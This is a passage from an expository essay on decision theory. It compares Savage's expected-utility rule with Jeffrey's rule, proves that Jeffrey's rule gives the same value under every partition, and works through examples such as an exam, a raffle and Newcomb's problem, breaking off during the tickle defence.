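# Partition Invariance in Jeffrey's and Savage's Decision Theories

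## Why Savage's rule needs the right states

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend on things the agent does not know. Most of it builds on expected utility. The agent lists the possible states of the world. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state, then adds up the products. The agent picks the act with the highest sum. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its classic form in 1954. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different rule, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms.

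A *partition* is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For example, "it rains tomorrow" and "it stays dry tomorrow" form a partition, and splitting the rain into drizzle and downpour gives a finer one. Jeffrey's rule gives an act the same value under every partition, a property known as *partition invariance*. Under Savage's rule, an act's value can depend on the partition, so an agent who uses the rule has to choose the partition carefully.

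### Acts, states and outcomes

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, introduces the parts of a decision with the example of making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The possible *acts* are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The possible *states* are that the egg is good or that it is rotten. Each act leads to an *outcome* in each state (Savage's word is "consequence"), such as a six-egg omelet, or no omelet and five good eggs wasted.

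A state, on Savage's definition, is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An act is a function from states to outcomes. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for instance, just is the function that takes "good" to a six-egg omelet and "rotten" to a ruined breakfast. If A is an act and S a state, A(S) is the outcome of A in S. With a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome, the value of an act is

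U(A) = Σ P(S) u(A(S)),

where the sum runs over all the states in the partition.

In easy cases the rule gives sensible results. In the draft textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Michael Titelbaum considers someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 0 in rain and −1 on a dry day, because carrying it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 in rain and 0 on a dry day. The rule gives −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it, so the person should take it, even though a dry day is more likely.

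The weights P(S) do not depend on the act. The person uses a probability of 0.3 for rain in both rows, which is harmless because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

### The student who skips the library

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the course chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She enjoys herself more if she skips the studying, and she cares a good deal about passing. Her utilities are these:

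| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Skip | 5 | −2 |

She notices that skipping is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. She will either pass or fail, so she concludes that she should skip.

Applied to this table, Savage's rule supports her conclusion whatever her probability p of passing. Studying has an expected utility of p − 8(1 − p) = 9p − 8, and skipping has 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2. Skipping is therefore better by 6 − 2p, which is always at least 4. As Titelbaum points out, this result is general. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it *dominates* the other, and a sum that uses the same weights for both acts must rank it higher.

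But studying helps people pass exams. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Each column of her table compares the two acts on the assumption that the exam result stays put while she changes her mind about the library. The result does not stay put. The comparison that matters most to her runs along the diagonal, between studying and passing (worth 1) and skipping and failing (worth −2). If she weights each row by the chances that go with that row, studying gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and skipping gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. (Weighting the states by their probability given the act is the idea behind Jeffrey's rule.)

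Briggs (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory*, calls the student's argument a "fatalist fallacy". The name fits because she reasons as if her result were already settled. Her conclusion may still be true. If she has a 20% chance of passing without studying, studying is worth the lost fun only if it raises that chance above roughly 82%. The argument is flawed because it doesn't depend on how much studying would help.

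Titelbaum retells an example of Jeffrey's in which a country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will do the same. War is worth −100 with the weapons and −50 without them, and peace is worth 0 with them and 50 without. Disarming is better in both war and peace, so it dominates arming. Yet someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms, which gives arming an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. These figures can be disputed, but the dominance argument is flawed because it would be unchanged even if they were right.

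### Choosing states that do not depend on the act

Briggs gives Savage an obvious reply to the student, which is that she has picked the wrong states. She needs act-independent states, meaning states that do not depend on what she does. "Pass" and "fail" are not like that. She can, however, ask what sort of examinee she is. Perhaps she knows enough to pass either way, perhaps she would pass only with study, and perhaps she would fail regardless. (If she is sure that studying cannot hurt, she can ignore the case in which it would make her fail.) Probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 fit her earlier estimates:

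| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only with study (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Skip | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Skipping is no longer better in every column. Savage's rule, unchanged, now gives 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1 for studying and 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 for skipping, the same values as before. The states, rather than the probabilities, now specify how the result depends on the act.

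Savage uses this device for a different purpose. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet can't say what outcome each act has in each state. Savage advises splitting the two states into four, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet.

"Depend" needs a more careful definition than the exam case suggests, and Schwarz distinguishes three kinds of independence. Two propositions are *logically independent* if every combination of truth and falsity is possible for them. They are *probabilistically independent* if learning one would not change the probability of the other, so that P(S|A) = P(S), where P(S|A) is the probability of S given the evidence that A is done. They are *causally independent* if neither causally influences the other.

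Logical independence is too weak a requirement to rule out the student's first table, since all four combinations of studying or not studying with passing or failing are possible. The table fails both the causal and the probabilistic standards, so the example doesn't show which of the two Savage's rule needs.

Sources disagree on whether Savage requires states to be causally or probabilistically independent of acts. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes the requirement as causal independence and, a paragraph later, as probabilistic independence. Briggs sees no good way to write a probabilistic requirement into Savage's framework. Savage assigns probabilities to sets of states and treats an act as a function on states, so "the probability of S given A" has no meaning unless someone adds to the framework. Thoma's explanation of decision tables describes states as conditions outside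 the agent's control, which sounds causal.

The difference matters because a state can be causally independent of an act but probabilistically dependent on it. Titelbaum imagines a drinker at a bar considering a third appletini. People with addictive personalities are more likely both to order one and to become smokers. The personality is genetic, and the drink does not cause smoking. The drinker's utilities are −99 for having the drink and becoming a smoker, 1 for having it and not becoming one, −100 for abstaining and becoming a smoker, and 0 for abstaining and not becoming one. Ordering is better by 1 whether or not the drinker becomes a smoker.

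Becoming a smoker is causally independent of the order but probabilistically dependent on it. Someone who requires only causal independence can therefore accept the table and should have the drink, while someone who requires probabilistic independence has to reject the table. If the drinker instead weights the rows by conditional probabilities, ordering is the worse choice if it raises the probability of becoming a smoker by more than one percentage point. Titelbaum thinks this result is plainly wrong, since abstaining would not change the drinker's genes.

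A state can also be probabilistically independent of an act that affects it. Suppose the student believes that studying helps, but also that she would only bring herself to study if she were badly prepared. The two effects might cancel exactly, so that learning that she studied would leave her probability of passing unchanged, even though studying improves her chances.

According to Schwarz, the choice between these two requirements distinguishes two theories of rational choice. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on how welcome the news of it would be, while in causal decision theory it depends on what the agent expects the act to bring about. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted, is the best-known case in which the two theories rank the options differently.

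### Outcomes that leave something open

Even when states are independent of the act in both senses, Savage's rule still needs each outcome to settle everything the agent cares about. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* lists this as a feature of a well-formed decision problem, along with the requirement that an outcome's value not vary with the act or state that produces it.

Suppose the prize is a day on a sailing boat, worth 10 to you in sun and 0 in rain. The chance of sun on the day is 0.6, and your number has a 0.1 chance of coming up. The organisers keep two drums, and your number is in the one they use when the forecast looks bad, so if it comes up, the chance of sun is only 0.3.

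The natural table has two states, "my number comes up" and "it does not". The prize seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the ticket is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Now put the weather into the states:

| | Number up, sun | Number up, rain | Number not up, sun | Number not up, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Utility of holding the ticket | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ticket is worth 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, half its value in the coarse table. If it costs the equivalent of 0.5, the coarse table favours buying it and the finer one favours keeping your money. Neither table breaks the rule about acts and states, because buying a ticket does not influence the weather or the draw and is no evidence about either. The error is in the coarse table's 6, which averages over all possible weather, even though you receive the prize only in the kind of weather that goes with a bad forecast.

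It would be unfair to count this against Savage's theory, because "My number comes up" leaves a relevant aspect of the world undescribed and so is not a state by his definition. Savage also saw the general problem and devoted a section of his book to it. In his example, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. We would normally treat these as sure outcomes, but how much Jones enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret choosing either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash. Savage calls a description that treats such prizes as outcomes a *small world*. The *grand world* is the full description, which settles everything Jones cares about.

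Savage holds that an agent can safely work in the small world when, for any two prizes, the expected difference in value between them is the same given any small-world event as it is overall. In the raffle, the boat trip is worth 6 more than nothing overall but 3 more than nothing if your number comes up, so the coarse table fails the test. Savage also gives a formula for the probability that an observer would infer from the agent's small-world preferences if those preferences were correct by the standards of the grand world. For your number coming up, the formula gives 0.1 × 3 / 6 = 0.05, so a sensible person who values the prize at 6 would have to bet as though the number had half its true chance. Strictly, this calculation requires adding something like a long run of coin tosses to the raffle, because Savage's axioms need states that can be divided very finely.

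Savage thought ordinary lotteries were safe because the numbers in the drum normally have nothing to do with the rest of a person's life. He considered the risk of being misled by a bad small world "remote", but admitted that he could find no usable test for one, since checking the equation means taking the grand world seriously. He called that difficulty a reason for caution.

The philosopher James Joyce observes in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) that Savage's rule is sure to give correct values only for grand-world decisions, while the decisions people face in real life are small-world ones. He concludes that every theory of rational choice must be partition invariant.

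Joyce and Binmore use "small world" differently, so this does not contradict Binmore's claim in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds and thought it ridiculous to apply it anywhere else. Binmore is writing about the scope of the problem. Savage did think it absurd to plan one's whole life in a single table, and wanted people to apply the theory to problems small enough to survey. Joyce's point is about how fully the outcomes are described. Even in a modest problem, the rule is guaranteed to work only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about.

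Bradley gives two reasons why the agent cannot always make the table fine enough by adding detail. If the world is not deterministic, there may be no further fact to add that fixes how a coin would land. Even in a deterministic world, nobody can think of every contingency that bears on an outcome, let alone give each one a probability. Bradley's example is the price of a bus ticket, which is trivial in most months but a real loss in a month of medical bills. Savage would surely have agreed about these human limits, since he says that even a picnic is beyond our power to plan in full. He was content to leave the choice of a small world to judgement and experience.

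The raffle suggests that choosing the right states takes a lot of judgement. Nothing in the two-state table looks wrong, and you can find out that the prize should be valued at 3 only by asking how the weather is related to the draw, which the table was supposed to let you ignore.

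## Jeffrey's rule and why every partition gives the same answer

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops Savage's division between acts, states and outcomes. In Savage's theory, as Briggs lays it out, the agent has preferences among acts, probabilities for states and basic values for outcomes. According to Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Jeffrey objects to the division because belief and desire concern the same things. For example, you can hope for rain tomorrow and also think it likely.

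Jeffrey therefore treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. "I study", "the exam is hard" and "I pass but have no fun" each have a probability and a *desirability*. The desirability of a proposition X, written des(X), measures how welcome the news that X is true would be. In Joyce's statement of the theory, an agent prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. She can have such preferences even about propositions she can do nothing about.

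For an act A and any partition, Jeffrey's rule is

des(A) = Σ P(E|A) des(AE),

where the sum runs over the members E of the partition and AE is the proposition that A and E are both true. The rule differs from Savage's in two places. The weight on E is its probability given the act, P(E|A), where Savage has the plain probability of a state. And the value in each cell of the table is des(AE), where Savage has the utility of a fixed outcome. AE can leave open things the agent cares about, because des(AE) is itself an average over whatever AE leaves open.

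### The proof

Call a description that settles every proposition a *world*, written w. The desirability of a proposition X is the average desirability of the worlds where X is true, with each world weighted by its probability given X:

des(X) = Σ P(w|X) des(w).

Now take an act A with a probability above zero, and any partition. Every world where the agent does A belongs to exactly one cell AE, so we can add up the worlds cell by cell. For a world w in the cell AE, P(w|A) = P(E|A) P(w|AE). In words, the probability of the world given the act is the probability of landing in that cell, times the probability of that world once we are in the cell. So

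des(A) = Σ_E Σ_{w in AE} P(w|A) des(w)

= Σ_E P(E|A) Σ_{w in AE} P(w|AE) des(w)

= Σ_E P(E|A) des(AE).

The last step applies the definition of desirability to AE. Cells with probability zero given A drop out. The proof uses only one fact about the partition, that each world falls in exactly one cell, so the cells can be causes of the act, effects of it, or unrelated to it.

Similarly, the average mark in a school year group equals the average of its class averages, weighted by class size. Moving pupils between classes can change the class averages and the weights, but not the average for the year.

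The result also holds in Bolker's version of the theory, which has no worlds because every proposition divides into more specific ones. Spohn shows that the product of a proposition's probability and desirability is additive over incompatible propositions. So P(A) des(A) is the sum of P(AE) des(AE) over the propositions E in the partition, and dividing both sides by P(A) gives Jeffrey's rule.

### The student's exam, divided two ways

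The student from the library example can now keep her first table, with "pass" and "fail" as the columns. Her probabilities of passing, 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she skips, supply the weights P(E|A). Jeffrey's rule therefore gives des(study) = 0.1 and des(skip) = −0.6, the same totals she reached earlier by weighting each row separately.

Suppose she would rather think about whether the exam is easy or hard. She gives each a probability of 0.5 whatever she does, and she cares about the difficulty only because it affects her result. If she studies, she is sure to pass an easy exam and 80% likely to pass a hard one. If she skips, her chances are 40% and zero. These figures fit the earlier ones, since the average of 1 and 0.8 is 0.9, and the average of 0.4 and 0 is 0.2. Each cell now leaves the result open, so she fills it with an average:

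| | Easy exam (0.5) | Hard exam (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 × 1 + 0 × (−8) = 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8 |
| Skip | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8 | 0 × 5 + 1 × (−2) = −2 |

Studying is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1, and skipping is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. If she instead uses all four combinations of difficulty and result, studying is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8), which is again 0.1.

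The comparison within columns does change. Skipping is better in both columns of the pass/fail table, while studying is better in both columns of the easy/hard table. Someone who simply chose the row that is better in every column would therefore make opposite choices depending on the table, even though both tables correctly describe the same decision. Comparing the totals leads to the same choice in either table.

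According to Briggs, Savage's rule agrees with Jeffrey's if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and each combination of act and state has only one possible outcome. The pass/fail table violates the first condition and the easy/hard table violates the second, but Jeffrey's rule works for both tables.

It also gives the correct total of 0.3 for the raffle with the two-state table. The desirability of holding the ticket when your number comes up already reflects the worse weather that goes with a win, so the entry in that cell is 3.

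The exam and the raffle illustrate separate advantages of Jeffrey's rule. Its weights, P(E|A), allow states to depend on the act, and its values, des(AE), make the answer the same however finely the possibilities are described. A rule could have one feature without the other. With Jeffrey's weights but a fixed utility of 6 for the boat trip, an agent would get the exam right and the raffle wrong. With Savage's weights and Jeffrey's values, she would get the raffle right but could still accept the fatalist argument about the exam. Joyce (1999), in the chapter "Evidential Decision Theory" of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, counts both features among the advantages of Jeffrey's theory over Savage's.

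The agent still has to get the entries right, because the proof guarantees only that tables with correct entries agree. Somebody who writes 6 in the raffle's winning cell, for example, has misjudged des(AE).

Sometimes the easiest partition to use is the set of outcomes. Schwarz gives the example of a choice between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, where nobody will flip the coin if you take the £10. Finding states for this problem is awkward because "the coin lands heads" is false whenever you take the £10. With Jeffrey's rule, you can instead use the probability of each prize given each option. If your utility is proportional to money, the two options are equally good.

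### The case for evidential decision theory

In the first edition of his book, Jeffrey told agents to choose the act with the highest desirability, which is the rule of evidential decision theory. The invariance seems to support him, because people can describe the same decision in many ways and a sound rule should give the same result for each description. Jeffrey's rule, unlike Savage's, meets this requirement.

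Schwarz adds an argument from the meaning of desirability. He notes that even causal decision theorists tend to accept that the desirability of a proposition is the weighted average of the desirabilities of its parts. If so, they have to hold that a rational agent sometimes turns down the more desirable of two acts. This sounds odd, but partly because of the word "desirable". In Jeffrey's sense, a desirable act is one that would be good news, and a causalist can deny that an agent should aim for good news.

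Evidential theory also does without the notion of causation. If Savage's rule needs causally independent states, an agent has to decide what her act can influence before she can draw up her table. With Jeffrey's rule, she can start with any partition and needs only conditional probabilities. Schwarz points out that these are much better understood than causation, a notion that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from philosophy.

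Jeffrey regarded this as the main virtue of his theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) quotes him as saying that the theory does without "the notion of a gamble or of any other causal notion". A gamble is a causal notion because a bet on rain, for example, is an arrangement in which rain would cause you to win a prize. Savage's theory depends heavily on such arrangements, since it requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. The paper gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it stays dry. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they believe cannot happen.

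The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on causal decision theory traces the wish to avoid causation partly to the positivists, who distrust notions that can't be defined in terms of observable phenomena. Causal theorists answer the argument from economy by rejecting positivism and trying to make causation clearer. The exam example also suggests that leaving out causation simplifies the theory less than it seems to, because the student arrives at 0.9 and 0.2 by assuming that studying helps people pass. Joyce reports that Jeffrey accepted that decision theory must take such causal beliefs into account, but hoped to analyse them as ordinary conditional probabilities. Joyce thinks this can't be done, but he states this without argument in his 2000 paper.

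Herrmann and colleagues weaken the argument from invariance by distinguishing frameworks from decision rules. A *framework* represents an agent's beliefs and desires, while a *decision rule* specifies which act to choose, given that representation. They classify Jeffrey and Bolker's theory as a framework. Evidential decision theory is one rule an agent can use within it, and causal decision theory is another, which changes how the agent supposes that she does A.

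Their own case for the framework rests on two other features. It is "rich" because the agent can have beliefs about what she will do, and "austere" because she does not have to rank things she considers impossible. They mention partition invariance only in a footnote, as a further advantage over Savage. In the discussion below the essay, one of the authors says the framework can accommodate causal theories such as Joyce's, though some of these may conflict with a strict reading of austerity.

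If the distinction is right, the invariance is a reason to measure desirability in Jeffrey's way. It is a reason to choose the most desirable act only if we also assume that choice should maximise desirability, in the sense of good news. The proof in this section does not establish that assumption, because it is about averages and applies equally to the desirability of things we do not choose, such as the weather.

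### Preferences that fit more than one set of beliefs

One drawback of Jeffrey's framework is that an agent's preferences can reveal less about her beliefs than they do in Savage's. Savage proved that if preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them. Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory does not guarantee a unique probability function.

The central axiom in Bolker's theorem is averaging. Bolker (1998), in notes for a talk also titled *The Logic of Decision*, states that if you prefer A to B and the two propositions are incompatible, then "A or B" ranks between them in your preferences. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, you would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty. The news that you will visit one or the other should then be better than the news that you will visit the Getty and worse than the news that you will visit the Museum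 of Jurassic Technology.

A second axiom, impartiality, connects preferences to probabilities. Take two incompatible propositions X and Y that are equally desirable, and a better one, Z, that is incompatible with both. "X or Z" is worse than Z because X lowers the average, and a more likely X lowers it more. If "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are equally good, then X and Y must be equally likely. The axiom requires this comparison to have the same result for every such Z.

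The test works well when X and Y are about equally desirable. When they are far apart, it may not settle which is likelier. Bolker showed exactly how much remains open. Fix the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0 (it is no news), and keep the unit fixed too. If P and des fit the agent's preferences, then so do

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + c des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X)(1 + c) / (1 + c des(X)),

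for any number c that keeps 1 + c des(X) safely above zero for every X. If news could be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only c = 0 would do, and the probabilities would be unique. If desirability has a limit in either direction, other values of c work as well.

Briggs has a good example. There is a noise at your door. It is either the post, bringing a bill or a letter from a friend, or a person, who may be the bill collector or the friend. You hope it is the post. Both of these assignments fit your preferences, and the second comes from the first by setting c to 0.05:

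| | Bill | Letter | Collector | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first assignment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Desirability, first assignment | −4 | 4 | −8 | 10 |
| Probability, second assignment | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Desirability, second assignment | −5.25 | 3.5 | −14 | 7 |

On both assignments, you hope it isn't a person. On the first, this is because the collector is more likely than the friend. On the second, the friend is more likely, but the collector would be awful enough to outweigh that. Your preferences fit both explanations, so we can't use them to determine which is correct.

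A higher des always goes with a higher des′, so the two assignments rank every act in the same order and evidential advice stays unambiguous. But having two assignments is a problem for anyone who hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from the laws of rational preference. Joyce shows that an agent whose preferences are bounded can satisfy all of Jeffrey's requirements on preference and still have beliefs that break the laws of probability. For example, she could be more confident of X than of Y, and also more confident that X is false than that Y is false.

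One response is to deny that rational agents have any beliefs beyond those their preferences reveal. Joyce finds this unbelievable, because it makes a person's ability to hold opinions depend on how strongly she wants things. He says a Buddhist who has got rid of all desire can still think some events unlikely.

Another response is to return to a theory like Savage's, which delivers unique probabilities. Joyce replies that such theories get this uniqueness by assuming an implausible supply of prospects. For any two events X and Y, there must be prospects A and B such that A is exactly as good if X happens as B is if Y happens, and as good if X fails as B is if Y fails. Savage gets these prospects from acts that have the same outcome in every state. When X is wonderful and Y is dreadful, there may be no believable prospects that meet both conditions.

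Joyce's own solution adds axioms for belief. The agent ranks propositions by confidence as well as by preference. The confidence ranking must obey Bruno de Finetti's rules and a continuity condition from C. Villegas. One of de Finetti's rules is that if you are more confident of X than of Y, adding the same alternative, incompatible with both, to each must not reverse the order. With two further conditions that connect the rankings, exactly one probability function fits both.

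This restores uniqueness, but gives up the idea that preferences alone determine beliefs. Joyce willingly accepts this because he considers the idea a relic of behaviourism, but a committed behaviourist would have to count it as a loss.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

If acts are propositions, they have probabilities. The usual definition of conditional probability requires an act A to have one, since P(E|A) is P(AE) divided by P(A). Spohn rejects Jeffrey's model because he thinks a theory of decision should contain no probabilities of acts.

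Spohn argues that an agent's probabilities for her own acts play no part in choice. She compares what she expects from each act and picks the one she likes best, however probable it is. These probabilities don't show up in her bets either, because she can win a bet on her own act by performing it, so she cares about the prize and not the odds. Spohn considers the objection that we say things like "it's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter". He takes this to mean that we are unlikely to face a situation in which wearing shorts would be the best choice, such as being offered 1,000 marks to do it.

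His principle also rules out unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on the act. If the student's probability of passing is 0.55 overall, 0.9 if she studies, and 0.2 if she doesn't, then her probability of studying has to be (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) extends the point about bets. Suppose the student prefers studying, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she studies. She should be willing to pay any price up to 10, since she can study and collect. If betting rates measure probabilities, she is certain that she will study. Skipping is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that an agent who is deliberating should not assign probabilities to her options. He accepts that she could do so coherently by giving up the link between probabilities and bets,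 but thinks the probabilities would then be useless.

In *Levi on causal decision theory*, Joyce (2002) defends act probabilities. Levi had used the argument against them to attack causal decision theory, so it is hardly a reason to prefer that theory to Jeffrey's. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning, but says that act probabilities are harmless as long as they do not affect the value of any act, and in Jeffrey's rule they don't. Whether the student is 10% or 90% sure that she will study, her chances of passing given each act remain 0.9 and 0.2, and the totals remain 0.1 and −0.6. Joyce thinks the bets show only that act probabilities are hard to measure.

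He also gives them a role in making decisions. To see herself as free, an agent must believe that deciding to do A will cause her to do A, and she reaches a decision by coming to believe that she has decided. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling. Adopting one provides the evidence for it, so she may adopt it without prior evidence.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this dispute is largely about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, while Levi's side reserves "belief" for states that respond to evidence. Both sides agree that, while deciding, an agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to choose. Liu and Price also note that P(E|A) need not be derived from P(A). Frank Ramsey thought that someone can have a degree of belief in E given A without having a definite degree of belief in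 A. Treating conditional probabilities as basic also helps an agent who is certain that she will study, since the usual definition would have her divide by zero when she works out the value of skipping.

Spohn's own repair of Jeffrey's model keeps only the probabilities of other things given each act. The proof of partition invariance still works, because it uses only probabilities given A. The student can no longer assign a desirability to "I study or I skip", but she doesn't need one to choose between studying and skipping.

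## What goes wrong in Newcomb's problem

A billionaire shows you two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or take both. Before you arrived, she studied your personality and predicted your choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You can't change its contents now. She correctly predicts 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both.

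This is Briggs's version of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. We assume you care only about money, every dollar is worth the same to you, and beforehand you think you are equally likely to make either choice.

### Two tables for the same choice

The obvious partition is by what the closed box contains:

| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
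|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Jeffrey's rule weights each cell by its probability given the act. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

You could also divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
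| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The prediction is 90% likely to be right whichever act you choose. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. These are the same values as before, as the invariance proof guarantees.

Savage instead uses unconditional probabilities. The closed box is as likely to hold the million as to be empty, so the contents table gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. The accuracy table still gives 900,000 and 101,000, because the unconditional probability of a right prediction is also 0.9. The contents table now favours taking both boxes, but the accuracy table still favours taking one.

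This conflict doesn't depend on the even odds on your own choice. If your probability of taking one box is q, the probability that the million is there is 0.1 + 0.8q. Changing q shifts both values in the contents table by the same amount, so taking both boxes is always ahead by 1,000.

Each partition is independent of your act either causally or probabilistically, but not both. The contents of the box are causally independent of your choice because the billionaire filled it earlier. They are probabilistically dependent on your choice because the chance of a million is 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. The accuracy of the prediction is probabilistically independent of your choice but causally dependent on it. If she has predicted that you will take one box, you can make her wrong by taking both.

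The advice to use act-independent states therefore doesn't settle the case until we say which kind of independence we mean. Schwarz notes that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like that of the student who skipped the library. Causalists object that the accuracy table holds "right" fixed when you switch from one box to two, although switching would make a right prediction wrong. Evidentialists object that assigning even odds in the contents table ignores how much your choice reveals about what's in the box.

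### The causalist diagnosis

Causal decision theorists think you should take both boxes, since you will get whatever is in the closed box either way and the open box adds $1,000. Schwarz supports this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice would leave you richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. You should follow her advice, and you already know what it will be, so you should take both boxes even without her signal.

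He also points out that an evidentialist would pay $500 not to learn what is in the closed box. Once she knew, her choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, so she should take both boxes by Jeffrey's rule. But people who take both usually find the closed box empty. If the billionaire's predictions are as accurate for people who look inside as for everyone else, looking has an expected value of $101,000 and not looking has an expected value of $900,000.

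Causalists argue that conditional probabilities mix two kinds of connection. The student is more likely to pass given that she studies because studying helps. You are more likely to get the million given that you take one box because your choice is a sign of what the billionaire predicted. Jeffrey's rule uses both probabilities as weights in the same way. This lets the student keep "pass" and "fail" as her states, but it also makes evidence about a fixed prediction count as a reason to take one box.

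David Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, calls the result "an irrational policy of managing the news". Jeffrey's rule favours taking one box whenever doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, so even a predictor who was right 50.1% of the time would be enough to produce this result.

Jeffrey's rule gives the same advice in both tables, and causalists think that advice is bad. Joyce does not blame partition invariance for this. In his 1999 chapter *Evidential Decision Theory*, he lists Jeffrey's "neat solution to the problem of small worlds" among the theory's advantages over Savage's. He rejects the theory as an account of rational choice because it sometimes recommends acts that are certain to leave the agent worse off. But he traces the error to "a mistaken assumption about the epistemic standpoint" from which agents should evaluate their acts, not to the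 theory's constraints on rational desire.

Jeffrey evaluates one-boxing from the standpoint of someone who has just learned that you took one box, and who should therefore be 90% confident that the million is there. Causalists think we should instead take the standpoint of someone asking what would happen if you took one box. That person should stay 50% confident that the million is there, because taking one box would not change what is inside.

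The arithmetic supports Joyce. Even if Jeffrey had allowed only the contents table, his rule would give 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Partition invariance ensures that the accuracy table gives the same values, but it isn't the reason one-boxing looks better.

### The argument that one-boxers end up richer

Some evidentialists defend one-boxing by pointing to the results. With these figures, people who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $101,000. If the only aim is to get money, one-boxers seem to be doing something right.

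Causalists answer that most two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because their closed box was empty, and they took the $1,000 that was available. Most one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000. The usual causalist summary, given in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

Schwarz uses two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde", to show that a group's success needn't be due to its choices. Pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but this is no reason for a dark-haired person to press it. The example is less effective against evidential theory, because people know their own hair colour. Pressing "blonde" therefore gives a dark-haired person no good news, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't recommend it either.

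Causalists can also agree that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, someone who expects to meet the billionaire should cultivate that disposition in advance, since doing so would lead the billionaire to put the million in the box. Causalists still consider it irrational to take one box when the time comes, because by then the choice can't affect the prediction.

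### Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells agrees with the causalists that you should take both boxes. He argues that an agent who applies Jeffrey's rule properly will also take both.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a tickle. Suppose your little finger tickles when the million is in the box and not otherwise. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents, so the tickle is said to *screen off* your choice from them. The million is then equally likely given either act, and Jeffrey's rule favours taking both boxes by 1,000.

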